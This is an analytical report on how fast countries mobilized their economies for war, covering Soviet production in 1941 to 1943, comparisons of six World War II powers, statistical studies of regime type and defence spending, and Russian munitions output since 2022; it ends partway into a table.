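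Nobody has worked out what share of those tanks the host factories could have built alone. The Soviet Union had been building up industry in the Urals and Siberia since the first Five-Year Plan, and the defeat of France in 1940 gave its leaders reason to speed up, according to the Stockholm School of Economics. Magnitogorsk and Kuznetsk, two steelworks from that programme, supplied much of the steel the country could still make after losing Ukraine. Without them, the evacuated tank factories would have had very little armour.

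Converting civilian factories mattered most for ammunition, which needed huge numbers of fairly simple parts. In 1943 plants outside the defence ministries, including those of the timber, chemical and transport ministries, made about a third of all ammunition. Some of that third probably came from evacuated plants, so it also counts towards the evacuation's contribution.

Lend-Lease contributed little to weapons output in 1942. Harrison (1998), in *The Soviet Union*, puts net imports that year at 7.8 billion rubles in prewar prices, while defence spending was 57.5 billion higher than in 1940. Even if all the imports had gone to the war effort, they would have covered only about 14 per cent of the increase. The weapons in the quarterly figures were all Soviet-made, though some contained imported metal. Aid became more important later, and it mattered more for transport, communications and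 food than for weapons.

In proportional terms, higher output per worker accounts for about two thirds of the growth in defence industry output between 1940 and 1942. The value of output rose 3.7 times, while the workforce grew by a little over half and output per worker more than doubled. Long production runs and longer hours could raise productivity wherever a factory was, in Gorky on the Volga as well as in Nizhny Tagil in the Urals.

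Even so, output probably could not have risen as high without the evacuation. The Soviet Union would have lost much of its capacity to assemble aircraft and tanks, along with the engineers who knew the designs. The factories in Gorky, Saratov and the east would still have expanded, so output would have surged in 1942, but by much less.

### What the rest of the economy lost

Harrison's estimates of output by sector show how much of the economy shrank as arms production grew.

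| Output, 1940 = 100 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defence industry | 160 | 369 | 455 |
| Armed forces | 141 | 220 | 230 |
| Civilian industry | 88 | 40 | 43 |
| Agriculture | 63 | 39 | 44 |
| Transport and communications | 92 | 53 | 61 |
| Construction | 65 | 30 | 32 |
| Whole economy | 86 | 66 | 73 |

By the official figures, between 1940 and 1942 steel output fell from 18.3 million tonnes to 8.1 million, coal output fell from 166 million tonnes to 76 million, and electricity output fell by about 40 per cent. Over the same period, the defence industry's share of rolled steel rose from 13 to 49 per cent and its share of fuel and power from 19 to 75 per cent, though the official reports may not have defined these shares consistently. On these figures, the amount of steel left for other users fell by about three quarters.

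The army and the arms factories also took people, horses and machinery from the farms. Between January 1941 and January 1943 the collective farm workforce fell from 35 million to 15 million, partly because Germany had occupied so much territory. Vera Ulyanova, who worked on a collective farm near Moscow, recalled that eight or ten women would harness themselves side by side to drag the plough. The loss of the occupied land can't explain the whole food shortage, because that land had also fed people who were now under German rule. About two thirds of the prewar population remained on Soviet-held territory in 1942, but farm output was only 39 per cent of its 1940 level, so output per head had fallen by about two fifths.

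Rations covered about half the population, mainly soldiers and state employees, and most of the calories came from bread. The official ration alone was too little for most people to live on, so they also grew vegetables, sold their possessions or bought food from peasants at prices that by 1943 were ten times the prewar level. Collective farmers had no state ration and lived on what the procurement agents left them and what they grew on their own plots. The railways carried some grain twice, because some farms handed over their seed grain to meet the quota and had to borrow it back in spring.

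Harrison thinks it likely that at least 2,000 civilians a day died prematurely in 1942, on top of about 9,000 soldiers. Many of the civilians were in besieged Leningrad or in the labour camps, where one prisoner in five died that year. In Siberian towns, far from the front, the death rate reached 29 per thousand in 1942, compared with 18 per thousand for the whole country in 1940. The rate fell after 1942 mainly because the old and the sick had already died.

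The evacuation made conditions worse in the regions that received it, because the new plants needed power, transport, housing and food that those regions didn't have. Harrison thinks the crisis of 1942 was in many ways deeper than that of 1941, partly because of the strain of absorbing the factories. He therefore rejects the defence of Stalin's industrial strategy that moving factories in wartime was still cheaper than building them further east in the 1930s, since people work harder in an emergency. One Moscow steelworks, which was running again in the Urals after 75 days, does fit that defence. Harrison also doubts that a better-run evacuation would have helped much, because workers and wagons were scarce whatever officials decided. In 1942 officials had a year's experience and still ran into much the same problems.

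### The labour decrees

A decree of June 1940 had made it a crime to leave a job without permission, to miss work without a good reason or to arrive more than 20 minutes late. People convicted of absence usually kept their jobs but lost up to a quarter of their pay for up to six months, while those who quit went to prison for two to four months. Court statistics from the Soviet archives show about 2 million convictions under this decree in the second half of 1940, and more than a million in each of 1941 and 1942.

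On 26 December 1941 a second decree put defence workers under something close to military law. Anyone who quit without permission was treated as a deserter and could get five to eight years. According to Harrison, about 200,000 people a year came before military tribunals on this charge. That equals about 8 per cent of the defence workforce in 1942, though the government later extended the decree to other industries. The tribunals convicted many people whom the police never found.

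The decrees probably didn't raise output much. In coal mining, where the penalties were also severe, productivity fell, as it did in British, German and Japanese mines. Harrison thinks the decrees helped mainly by convincing people that nobody else would get away with standing aside from the war effort.

Compulsion was more useful for moving people into jobs. Early in 1942 the aircraft ministry had 215,000 vacancies, and the shipbuilding, tank, armament and ammunition ministries had another 150,000. A third of the workers who joined the defence industry that year were civilians without jobs whom the government had conscripted. But the government didn't put one system in charge of allocating labour until November 1942, when arms output was already near its peak. Until then, agencies competed for the same people.

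### How close the economy came to collapse

In *The USSR and Total War*, Harrison (2005) asks why the Soviet economy didn't collapse in 1942. The war effort was taking 61 per cent of national output, which left too little to replace worn-out machinery or feed everyone. Harrison suspects that the country could not have met the minimum needs of both soldiers and civilians from its own production. Because an economy can live off its capital for some time, he also has to explain how decline could turn into collapse.

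In his model, each citizen either serves the war effort or looks after himself, for example by stealing food or leaving his job. The reward for service is a share in the benefits of avoiding conquest, which shrinks as more people stop serving and defeat becomes likelier. At first, theft also becomes less rewarding as thieves multiply, because there is less to steal and a greater risk of punishment. But once defeat looks likely, theft becomes attractive again, because the authorities are losing control and the invader may let thieves keep what they took.

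Suppose, with invented numbers, that $x$ is the share of people who steal, and that the rewards are:

$$\text{service} = M(1-x), \qquad \text{theft} = 120 - 400x + 400x^2$$

$M$ is larger when the country has more to defend. If $M$ is 100, the rewards for theft and service are equal when 7 per cent of people steal and again when 68 per cent do. The lower point is stable, because if a few more people steal, theft becomes less rewarding than service and they go back to work. At 68 per cent, any further theft makes stealing more attractive than service, and soon everyone steals.

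Suppose an invasion destroys enough to reduce $M$ to 60. Theft settles at 25 per cent, and the point of collapse moves down to 60 per cent. With $M$ at 40, theft settles at 40 per cent and the point of collapse is 50 per cent. When $M$ is below about 38, there is no stable point, so the war effort collapses even if nobody's opinion of the government has changed.

Harrison finds plenty of behaviour that fits the model. In October 1941, with the Germans near Moscow and a false rumour that Stalin had fled, crowds rioted and looted public property. Collective farmers secretly agreed how to divide up the fields before the Germans came. Thieves looted some evacuation trains. People stole rations and forged ration cards throughout the war.

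Stalin responded by making defection more dangerous. He had people executed for spreading defeatist rumours, some of which may have been true, and he posted troops behind the lines to shoot soldiers who retreated without orders. Hitler unintentionally helped him by offering Russians almost nothing if they changed sides. Lend-Lease made loyalty a little more rewarding. Without any imports, the Soviet government could have kept military spending the same only by cutting all other uses of resources by about a tenth in 1942 and about a fifth in 1943. According to Khrushchev's memoirs, Stalin said several times that the country would have lost the war without Allied aid.

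Harrison admits that nobody can measure how close the economy was to collapse. Some of his most striking examples come from 1941, but arms output rose in almost every category through 1942, which would be surprising if the war effort was already collapsing. His model also makes the chance of defeat depend only on production, though news from the front must have mattered at least as much. The figures for investment, farm output and deaths all support his claim that the war effort was unsustainable, which is more convincing than his claim that people were about to abandon it.

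By the winter of 1941 Soviet leaders understood that they had to revive civilian industry, but the army's needs were so urgent that in 1942 they managed only a series of crash programmes. In 1943 imports more than doubled. The share of its own output that the country spent on the war fell from 56 to 51 per cent, and the share of workers who were fighting or supplying the war from domestic resources fell from 52 to 42 per cent. Steel, transport and farming began to recover.

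The reversal was fairly mild. The defence industry kept growing in 1943, although monthly output of tanks and guns fell below late-1942 levels. Harrison thinks better planning was more a result than a cause of the recovery, which he credits mainly to Stalingrad and Allied aid. Even so, the crisis shows a danger of being able to move resources by decree. In 1942 the Soviet government could take coal and workers from the rest of the economy faster than it could tell how much this was damaging its arms factories.

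### What a democracy could not have done

An elected government could hardly have sent hundreds of thousands of workers to military tribunals for leaving their jobs, or run camps where a fifth of the prisoners died in a year. These measures probably added little to arms output, though prisoners did a lot of mining, logging and construction. Taking grain from hungry villages probably mattered much more, because it kept the army and the cities other than besieged Leningrad supplied with bread. A democracy whose voters were mostly peasants would have found it extremely difficult to take that grain.

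Any government that had lost so much land so quickly would have had to take many of the other measures too, such as moving factories to avoid losing them, lengthening working hours and letting civilian consumption fall. Democracies also conscripted labour. Britain began to conscript unmarried women in December 1941, before the Soviet Union made all adults liable for war work, and British courts fined and occasionally jailed workers for persistent absence.

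The closest democratic parallel is probably France in the First World War. In autumn 1914 it lost the region that made most of its steel and mined about half of its coal, yet it raised shell production more than tenfold within two years. The government brought skilled men back from the army to the factories, most of which it left in private hands. But the front soon stopped moving, and France could import coal, steel and food by sea from the start. No democracy has kept fighting after an invasion on the scale of 1941, so nobody knows whether one could.

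It is also unclear how much of the Soviet coercion a different government would have needed. Many people were undecided in the first months of the war, and some hoped the Germans would give peasants their land back. Harrison thinks fear of Stalin's police kept the undecided on the Soviet side until German atrocities turned most of them against the invader. But the regime had made enemies of many peasants by taking that land. A government that had treated its villages better would have had less control over the grain in 1941, but it would also have needed to frighten fewer people into fighting.

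## Mobilization speed in six countries, 1938 to 1945

Of the six great powers with comparable records, the Soviet Union made the largest two-year shift of national income into its war effort. Germany and Italy, also dictatorships, made the two smallest. Britain and the United States were the only democracies of the six. Japan was authoritarian but had no single dictator, since the army, the navy and the civilian ministries shared power.

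### Military spending as a share of national income

Most of these figures come from Harrison's 1998 overview of the six war economies. The 1938 figures are from Harrison (1988), *Resource mobilization for World War II*, and are slightly high by comparison because they are based on a narrower definition of national income.

| Per cent of national income | 1938 | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
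| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | 17 | 23 | 40 | 52 | 64 | 70 | – |
| Soviet Union | – | – | 17 | 28 | 61 | 61 | 53 |
| Britain | 7 | 15 | 44 | 53 | 52 | 55 | 53 |
| United States | – | 1 | 2 | 11 | 31 | 42 | 42 |
| Japan | – | 22 | 22 | 27 | 33 | 43 | 76 |
| Italy | – | 8 | 12 | 23 | 22 | 21 | – |

(The Soviet figures are in prewar prices. Weapons became so much cheaper during the war, and food so much dearer, that wartime prices would hide much of the burden.)

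The early columns mostly reflect when each government decided to arm. Germany and Japan were already spending over a fifth of their income on the military in 1939. Until March 1938 the British government insisted that rearmament must not interfere with normal trade, and the United States was spending only 2 per cent in 1940.

Once Britain was at war, its share rose by 29 percentage points in a single year. Germany's never rose by more than 17 in a year. Only the Soviet Union in 1942 and Japan in 1944 had larger increases than Britain, at 33 points each.

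Harrison also compares the largest rise each country achieved over two years, shown in the third column below. The last column, added for this report, uses his estimates of national income to show how much military spending grew relative to the economy each country started with.

| | Years | Rise in the share, points | Rise as a percentage of the first year's income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soviet Union | 1940–42 | 44 | 23 |
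| Japan | 1942–44 | 43 | 40 |
| Britain | 1939–41 | 38 | 48 |
| United States | 1941–43 | 32 | 44 |
| Germany | 1939–41 | 29 | 33 |
| Italy | 1939–41 | 15 | 14 |

The Soviet Union drops from first place to fifth because its national income fell by about a third between 1940 and 1942. Military spending of 61 per cent of the smaller income equalled about 40 per cent of 1940 income, 23 points more than the 17 per cent spent in 1940. In Britain and the United States, both national income and the share of it spent on the military were rising.

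The rise in the share of the economy devoted to war better measures how far a government redirected the resources it still had. By that measure the Soviet record is remarkable, because taking a bigger share of a shrinking economy is much harder. But the absolute size of the war effort grew faster in both democracies.

Kazenkov, Popov and Ermakov argue in *That is why Mark Harrison is "right and wrong"* that economic circumstances affected the scale of mobilization more than the political system did, and that the income a country lost to the war was often a central factor. This is partly arithmetic, because when national income falls, the military's share of it rises even if military spending stays the same. But arithmetic can't fully explain the increase in the Soviet Union, where military spending more than doubled while income fell.

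The United States had the easiest start. According to Gropman, 5 million Americans were still unemployed at the end of 1941, so factories could hire people without taking them from other work. Harrison estimated in a 1988 article that growth in national income covered about two thirds of the increase in American war spending, just over half of the British increase and at most a third of the German one. American household consumption kept rising throughout the war.

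The same article corrects a double count. The United States included the weapons it gave to its allies in its own military spending, and the allies then included them in theirs. If each country's total includes only what it supplied itself, military spending peaked at 54 per cent of national income in the United States and 47 per cent in Britain, although historians had usually ranked Britain higher. The Soviet peak was 66 per cent, in 1942, and Germany had reached 60 per cent by 1943.

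Countries also split military spending differently between weapons and soldiers. In 1940 Britain spent about four times as much on munitions as on military pay, and the Soviet Union more than three times as much, while Germany spent about the same on each. Soviet conscripts earned very little, which exaggerates the Soviet ratio, but the comparison with Britain helps explain how Germany could spend so much and still fall behind in weapons.

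### Weapons output

In 1942 the Soviet Union made 24,700 tanks and self-propelled guns and Germany made 6,200. By Harrison's figures, the Soviet Union also made about three times as many rifles, machine guns and artillery pieces that year, and 23 times as many mortars. By 1944 Germany was making more of all four than the Soviet Union. Soviet mortar output had fallen from 230,000 to 7,000, presumably because the army had enough. So the Soviet advantage was mostly in timing, which mattered a great deal because the Soviet Union came closest to losing in 1942.

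In 1946, Raymond Goldsmith, who had run the economics and planning division of the American War Production Board, estimated the total volume of munitions. His figures, which Harrison reproduces in his 1988 article, leave out Italy.

| Billions of dollars, 1944 US prices | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 1.5 | 4.5 | 20 | 38 | 42 |
| Soviet Union | 5 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 14 | 16 |
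| Britain | 3.5 | 6.5 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Germany | 6 | 6 | 8.5 | 13.5 | 17 |
| Japan | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |

In 1942 American output grew by $15.5 billion, more than the Soviet Union or Germany made that year. The United States made about 27,000 tanks in 1942, slightly more than the Soviet Union, though it had almost no tank industry two years earlier.

The archival figures that Harrison used put Soviet output near its peak by the end of 1942. Goldsmith's earlier figures suggest a slower build-up than Britain's, with Soviet output in 1942 at 72 per cent of its 1944 volume and British output at 82 per cent. The archival figures deserve more weight because Goldsmith was writing long before the Soviet government released much information about its war production.

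### How steeply output rose

To compare speeds more formally, Harrison fitted a logistic curve to each country's war production up to its peak. This is an S-shaped curve, in which output grows slowly at first, then quickly, and finally levels off towards a ceiling:

$$y = \frac{k}{1 + e^{a+bt}}$$

Here $y$ is output as a fraction of the country's wartime peak, and $t$ is the time in years from that peak, with earlier dates negative. The curve's ceiling is $k$, and $a$ shifts the curve earlier or later. A rising curve has a negative $b$, and output climbs faster the further $b$ is from zero.

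Harrison does not convert $b$ into years, so the dates and durations below are calculated from Harrison's values of $a$ and $b$. Output reaches 10 per cent of the ceiling when $e^{a+bt}$ equals 9, and 90 per cent when it equals one ninth. Between those points $a+bt$ falls by the natural logarithm of 81, or about 4.39, so the climb takes 4.39 divided by the absolute value of $b$.

| | $b$ | 10% of ceiling | 90% of ceiling | Years between |
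| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | −1.80 | mid-1941 | late 1943 | 2.4 |
| Britain, First World War | −1.56 | early 1915 | early 1918 | 2.8 |
| Soviet Union | −1.32 | early 1940 | mid-1943 | 3.3 |
| Britain, Second World War | −1.01 | mid-1939 | autumn 1943 | 4.4 |

The Soviet Union falls between the two democracies, and Harrison considers the differences among these four curves "not great". The curves for Britain's two wars differ by a year and a half, more than the gap between the United States and the Soviet Union. Britain was a parliamentary state in both wars, so something other than regime type can make a curve much steeper or flatter.

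No plausible logistic curve fits German output. The best fit Harrison could find has a ceiling 569 times Germany's actual peak, which would mean that German industry had barely started to mobilize in July 1944. A logistic curve that far below its ceiling is almost the same as steady growth, here about 41 per cent a year. Unlike output in the other countries, German output never climbed rapidly and then levelled off.

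Harrison concludes that Germany approached its peak too gradually and that its mobilization was a comparative failure. This seems right for the years up to 1943. The end of the German series is harder to interpret, because output stopped growing while Germany was being heavily bombed and losing territory. Nobody knows where output would have levelled off otherwise, so nobody can calculate how long Germany took to get from 10 to 90 per cent of that level.

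The durations for the other countries are also less exact than they look. The British series starts in the last quarter of 1939, after the point where the curve puts output at 10 per cent, so the earliest part of the climb is extrapolated. The United States started from almost nothing, and the data cover nearly its whole climb. A country that built up a large arms industry before its series begins tends to have a flatter curve, even if it later expanded quickly.

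The frequency of the data varies too. The American figures are monthly from 1942, the Soviet ones are quarterly from 1941, and the British figures for the First World War are five annual totals. Harrison had only one Soviet figure for 1940 and counted it four times. A smooth curve can also miss a sudden surge. On the fitted curve, Soviet output in the last quarter of 1942 was about 82 per cent of its peak, but actual output was at least 95 per cent. Soviet output therefore rose faster in 1942 than the figure of 3.3 years suggests.

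Outside events also changed the shape of the curves. The Soviet Union lost factories and suppliers to the German invasion while its output was still rising. Britain could let its own output level off because the United States was supplying a growing share of its weapons. By 1944, almost 40 per cent of British armaments came from overseas.

These durations exclude the time each government took to decide to mobilize. The American climb was the shortest of the four, but it began about two years after the war in Europe did.

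Neither the Soviet nor the American government was well organized while output was growing fastest. By mid-1942 American agencies had signed war contracts worth more than the national product of 1941, and they competed with each other for the materials to fill them. According to Harrison's 1988 article, the United States needed eighteen months to sort out which agency did what, and the Soviet Union took just as long to coordinate its war economy fully from the centre. Britain was more orderly, with committees under the minister Sir John Anderson allocating resources for everything except aircraft production, but its output rose less steeply than that of the other two.

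### Japan

Japanese army officers studied Germany's defeat in the First World War and concluded that Japan needed its own supplies of raw materials for a long war. This was one reason Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931. But the economy moved to a wartime basis only in 1937, according to Harrison (2009), in *Japan*.

In May 1937 Japan's army ministry drew up a five-year plan under which Japan and Manchuria would make nearly eight times as many aircraft in 1941 as in 1936, and five times as much pig iron. Full-scale war with China broke out two months later. The plan had assumed peace, as Okazaki and Okubo (2024) explain in *Japan's economic warfare in the 1930s and early 1940s*. Japan now had to supply an army in the field while trying to build new factories.

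Japan's military spending then stayed at 22 per cent of national income until 1940. Harrison points out that Japan faced only weak enemies in these years, so its leaders may not have seen much need for more. Even after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the share was only 33 per cent in 1942.

By then imports were the main problem. In 1940 Japan had bought 77 per cent of its imported oil from the United States, which stopped selling in August 1941. Japan conquered the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies within months of entering the war, but it still had to bring the oil home by sea. Atsushi Oi, a naval officer, had warned before the war that transport would be the hardest part, but his colleagues did not take him seriously. Japanese planners had expected to lose at most a million tons of cargo ships in a full year, but American attacks sank more than 600,000 tons in the third quarter of 1943. The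 navy did not set up a headquarters for escorting merchant ships until November of that year.

Japan could raise output quickly where it concentrated its effort. From 1942 the navy took control of merchant shipbuilding and had each private yard build only one or two standard types. Okazaki and Okubo find that the yards launched about 60,000 tons of cargo ships a quarter in 1942 and 200,000 to 300,000 in 1944. Combat aircraft output more than tripled over the same two years. This looks like the fast reallocation that central direction is supposed to make possible, but the new ships never made up for the losses. The last large rise in military spending, to 76 per cent of national income, came in 1944, shortly before the economy collapsed.

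### Italy

Italy's military spending peaked at 23 per cent of national income in 1941, about the level that Germany and Japan had reached before the European war. Italian factories made about 3,000 tanks in the whole war, and their aircraft output was already falling in 1942.

Mussolini's government had wide economic powers. From 1935 nobody could import goods, found a company or issue shares without official permission, and in 1940 the government froze wages. Astore, Perugini and Santoro (2026), in *Financing the Fascist Wars*, describe how the central bank also paid for arms by creating money, much as Germany's had. But when the Nazis came to power, Germany had many idle factories and unemployed workers, so new money could put them to work. Italy had little spare capacity when it began to prepare for a long war in 1936. It had to build new plants first, and in the meantime the extra spending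 pushed up prices. The finance minister, Paolo Thaon di Revel, worried about inflation throughout.

Italy was also fighting before 1940. It invaded Ethiopia in 1935, sent troops to Spain from 1936 and occupied Albania in 1939. The government's self-sufficiency plans set most of their targets for 1941, but Mussolini entered the war in June 1940. The British blockade then cut off much of Italy's imported coal and oil. Harrison considers this loss of imports the main reason for Italy's failure, as for Japan's.

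It is hard to say how much of this was the regime's fault. A democratic Italy would have had just as little coal, but it might not have fought three other wars first or gone to war with Britain.

### Drawing conclusions from six countries

Germany and the Soviet Union were both dictatorships, but only one of them mobilized quickly, so dictatorship is not sufficient for fast mobilization. The American record shows that it isn't necessary either. Each conclusion needs only one sound counterexample, so the small number of countries doesn't weaken them.

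It is much harder to tell whether dictatorship helps or hurts on average. Germany might have mobilized even more slowly as a democracy, and the Soviet Union might have mobilized faster without Stalin's purges.

Britain and Germany are probably the closest match, since they had similar incomes per head and entered the war in the same week. Britain's war effort, counting only domestic resources, rose from 2 to 31 per cent of national income between 1938 and 1940, while Germany's rose from 18 to 36 per cent. By this measure, the democracy mobilized faster. But Germany had already put its unemployed to work by 1938, while Britain still had many unemployed workers. Britain could also import from most of the world, and the sea protected its factories from the German army.

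The United States shared these last two advantages and was richer still, so most of what distinguished the two democracies from the other four countries had nothing to do with elections. Even if the two democracies had been the fastest on every measure, that would be weak evidence that regime type mattered. There are 15 ways to pick two countries out of six, so the democracies would have a 1 in 15 chance, or about 7 per cent, of being the two fastest if regime type made no difference. Researchers usually want less than 5 per cent before they rule out luck. The actual ranking fits that pattern much less neatly and changes with the measure.

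Historians of these war economies have already been misled by a small sample. As Harrison recounts in his 1998 overview, they used to compare mainly the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States. The Soviet Union mobilized the largest share of its income, was closest to the fighting and had the most central planning, and the United States came last on all three. Both distance and planning therefore seemed to explain mobilization very well. Then historians looked at Japan and Italy. Japan planned heavily and still mobilized late, and Italy's share did not rise even when the front reached its own territory. Better evidence on Germany also removed what had looked like another supporting case, an economy that bureaucratic infighting had kept from mobilizing. (Harrison lists his own 1988 article among the works that had taken this view of Germany.)

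*World War II*, a set of lecture slides by Harrison (2019), suggests that a country entering a war benefited from having either a wealthy market economy or totalitarian control combined with indifference to harm to its own people, and that "nothing in between made much difference". This describes the six countries well, but the claim about totalitarian control rests on the Soviet Union alone, a weakness it shares with Harrison's estimate of what the command economy added.

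## Statistical studies of regime type, and Russia's war production since 2022

Six countries are too few to separate the effect of dictatorship from their other differences, so political scientists have compared wartime spending across many more countries. They disagree about whether democracies or dictatorships devote more resources to a war, and none of the main studies measures how quickly a country reaches full output. Russia's war in Ukraine is better evidence on speed, because there are estimates of Russian arms production for several dates, and Ukraine and its suppliers were expanding their own production at the same time.

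### Spending in peace and war

Most of these studies measure the defence burden, which is military spending as a share of national income. Goldsmith (2007), in *Defense effort and institutional theories of democratic peace and victory*, used data from 1886 to 1997. He found that democracies spend less than other states in peacetime and keep fewer soldiers, but make a greater effort once at war. Political competition seemed to explain most of these differences. He found little evidence for selectorate theory's claim that large winning coalitions matter.

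Carter and Palmer (2015), in *Keeping the Schools Open While the Troops are Away*, found nearly the opposite for all states between 1950 and 2001. In wartime, autocracies raised military spending more than democracies did and cut social spending more. Carter and Palmer argue that this is because elected leaders need the support of ordinary people, who value social spending more than a dictator's inner circle does.

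The two results may differ because they cover different periods. Goldsmith's data include both world wars. After 1950 the richest democracies mostly fought limited wars far from home, which they could lose without being conquered. The defence analyst Todd Harrison (2026), in *What It Takes to Mobilize for War*, notes that American defence spending has passed 10 per cent of national income in only one war since 1945, the Korean War, when it reached 14 per cent. Carter and Palmer may therefore have mostly measured how democracies behave in wars that require only limited effort.

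According to *Democracy, external threat, and military spending* (2021), which covers 1952 to 2000, democracies without a serious foreign threat spent considerably less on their armed forces than non-democracies, but threatened democracies spent no less. Autocracies were nearly twice as likely to face such a threat. So some of the apparent effect of regime type is probably due to dangerous neighbours, although dictators can create that danger themselves by invading other countries.

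Orsun (2020), in *Dimensions of Democracy and Military Expenditure*, tried to reconcile the conflicting results by splitting democracy into inclusiveness, the share of adults who can vote, and contestation, how far the government tolerates opposition. In data on 159 countries from 1950 to 2000, going from the least to the most inclusive system raised the wartime defence burden by 37.6 per cent, and going from the most to the least contestation raised it by 29.9 per cent.

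These effects nearly cancel out for a full democracy. Suppose a dictatorship that allows neither voting nor opposition spends 10 per cent of its income on a war. On Orsun's estimates, a similar dictatorship that lets everyone vote but bans opposition would spend 13.8 per cent, and a full democracy 10.6 per cent. Whether dictatorships appear to spend more than democracies therefore depends on how common each kind of dictatorship is in the sample. Orsun's explanation for the effect of voting is less convincing, because it assumes that a ruler needs majority support if everyone can vote. Belarus, one of his examples of a country with broad voting rights but no real contestation, suggests that a ruler can stay in power without it.

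There are also doubts about the statistics. Orsun criticizes Goldsmith for mixing current and year-old values of different variables, and for allowing for differences between regions but not between countries. Reiter and Stam (2002), in *Democracies at War*, found no significant link between regime type and wartime effort. Goldsmith suggested that their data were worse, since they had used industrial statistics in place of national income. But Biles (2013), in *Butter Versus Guns?*, points out that they also found no link between regime type and the share of the population in uniform, which poor income data can't explain. A wider problem, noted in *Democratic Militarism* (2014), is that military spending drifts over time instead of returning to a stable average, and two drifting series can easily look related when they aren't.

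Carter and Palmer's first study comes closest to measuring speed, because it compares how much spending changes when a war begins. But a yearly figure can't distinguish a government that decides in January and spends slowly from one that decides in June and spends quickly. Spending also doesn't show when the weapons arrive, as Germany found in 1941.

### Paying for wars and winning them

Carter and Palmer's second study, *Regime type and interstate war finance* (2016), examined how states pay for wars. Dictatorships again cut non-military spending more than democracies did. Neither kind of regime relied much on higher taxes or inflation in recent wars, and Carter and Palmer found little support for the idea that democracies borrow more. This weakens the argument that cheap credit gives democracies an advantage, at least in modern wars. *The Political Economy of War Finance*, which covers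 wars from 1823 to 2003, also concludes that regime type plays at best a small part in how states pay for wars, and that public support, fear of inflation, a capable bureaucracy and access to foreign currency matter more.

Reiter and Stam calculate that democracies have won more than three quarters of their wars since 1815. They argue that democracies win because elected leaders avoid starting wars they might lose, and because soldiers from democratic societies show more initiative. They reject the explanations that democracies win because they are richer or extract more from their economies.

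Even the link between democracy and victory is uncertain. Downes found that it stops being statistically significant once draws count as outcomes. Desch objected that democracies have often won alongside dictatorships. The Second World War counts as a victory for Britain and the United States, though the Soviet Union did most of the fighting against Germany on land. Lytvyn and Demchenko (2026) again find that democracy combined with a parliamentary system is associated with military success, but they deliberately leave out economic variables and alliances, which could explain much of the pattern. Victory is also a poor measure of mobilization speed, since a country can win after mobilizing slowly, as the United States did, or lose after mobilizing quickly.

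### How Russia mobilized

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 and evidently expected to win quickly. By the end of March its troops were retreating from Kyiv. In July a new law barred companies from refusing military contracts and let the government impose overtime and night work in arms plants. On 21 September President Putin ordered a partial call-up of 300,000 reservists, and in October he set up a council under the prime minister to coordinate military supplies. By early 2023 many arms factories were working around the clock.

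Measured from the retreat from Kyiv, the decision lag was about three and a half months for the supply law and almost six for the call-up. That was not especially fast, given that nobody could block Putin. Ukraine's government ordered general mobilization on the day of the invasion, though its decision was easier because enemy tanks were approaching the capital.

Putin also seems to have worried about public opinion. Hundreds of thousands of Russians left the country after the call-up, and in the following years Russia recruited mainly by paying volunteers large bonuses. Ukraine's elected leaders hesitated over conscription too. Todd Harrison notes that they waited two years before lowering the minimum age from 27 to 25.

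Russian military spending rose from about 4 per cent of national income before the war to nearly 7 per cent, or over a third of the federal budget, according to *Europe's systemic challenge* (Wolff, 2025). The Soviet Union spent 61 per cent in 1942. Ukraine spent 37 per cent in 2023, the second-highest share for any country in modern data. Foreign aid helped by paying for much of Ukraine's civilian budget, and the war raised the share by shrinking the economy, but Ukraine still committed a much larger part of its resources than Russia, which has kept most of its economy civilian.

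Russia's defence budget buys a lot, however, because wages and prices there are low. Bruegel's *Fit for war in decades* puts the budget at $120 billion or more, which buys about as much as $400 billion would in the United States. Wolff argues that Europeans underestimated Russia because they ignored this difference and assumed that autocracies were worse at mobilizing than they are.

### Shells

The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service estimates in *Russia expands large calibre ammunition production and stockpiles for potential future conflicts* that Russia made about 7 million shells, mortar rounds and rockets in 2025, 17 times as many as in 2021. The agency put the 2024 total at 4.5 million, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia ramps up shell production in preparation for next war* (2026). Defense News' *Estonian spies believe Europe's collective deterrence push is working* (2026) puts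 the cost of the 2025 rounds at about 1 trillion roubles ($12.6 billion), which works out at about $1,800 each.

The 17-fold increase probably exaggerates how much Russian industry grew. Russia made only about 400,000 rounds in 2021, partly because it had up to 20 million in storage and little need for more. Zayakin (2026), in *Explosive growth*, used railway freight records to track the acids and other chemicals used to make explosives, and concluded that explosives production had only tripled from its prewar level. Both estimates could be right if much of the prewar output of explosives went into other products, or if some of the rounds counted as new are refurbished old ones. But the tripling is a better guide to how much the slowest part of the supply chain has expanded.

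The Estonian agency says that Russian factories raised output in 2022 and 2023 mainly by restarting idle capacity. Because this capacity already existed, output rose with little delay at first. Later growth came mostly from large investments, and by 2025 Russia had new plants as well.

Imports filled part of the gap in the meantime. Zayakin found that 59,000 tons of explosive materials entered Russia through its far eastern ports between August 2025 and February 2026, most likely from North Korea. If all of it had been heavy artillery rounds weighing 60 kilograms each with their charges, that would be about a million, or two to three months of Russian fire at recent rates. For earlier deliveries, Open Source Centre, a British research group, counted 4.2 to 5.8 million rounds up to March 2025, while South Korean intelligence claimed about 12 million by that July. Zayakin trusts the lower estimate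 more because South Korea published no evidence for its figure.

Russia kept importing shells even though it apparently made more than it used. It now fires 10,000 to 15,000 rounds a day, or 3.7 to 5.5 million a year, well below its estimated output of 7 million. The Estonian agency thinks Russia is rebuilding its stockpile for a possible future war. Some of the imports could serve the same purpose, since Zayakin found that they usually went first to depots in the rear. A shortage of working guns may also be limiting how many shells Russia fires. The commentator Smart (2026) writes in *Russia Stockpiles NEW HOWITZERS Near Finland as Frontline Guns Fail* that barrels are wearing out faster than factories can replace them.

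Meneguzzo, Minniti and Pili (2026), in *Russia's munitions race will be decided by the slowest layer*, argue that to keep fighting, a country's production and imports together must match what it uses, because stocks can cover a shortfall only for a while. Russia fell short in 2022, when it fired up to 60,000 rounds a day, but its inherited stockpile gave it about two years to expand production. Few democracies had a comparable stockpile.

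### Tanks, missiles and drones

Re: Russia (2024) reports estimates by the Kiel Institute, a German economics institute, of how many weapons reached the Russian army each quarter.

| Weapons supplied per quarter | October to December 2022 | April to June 2024 | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
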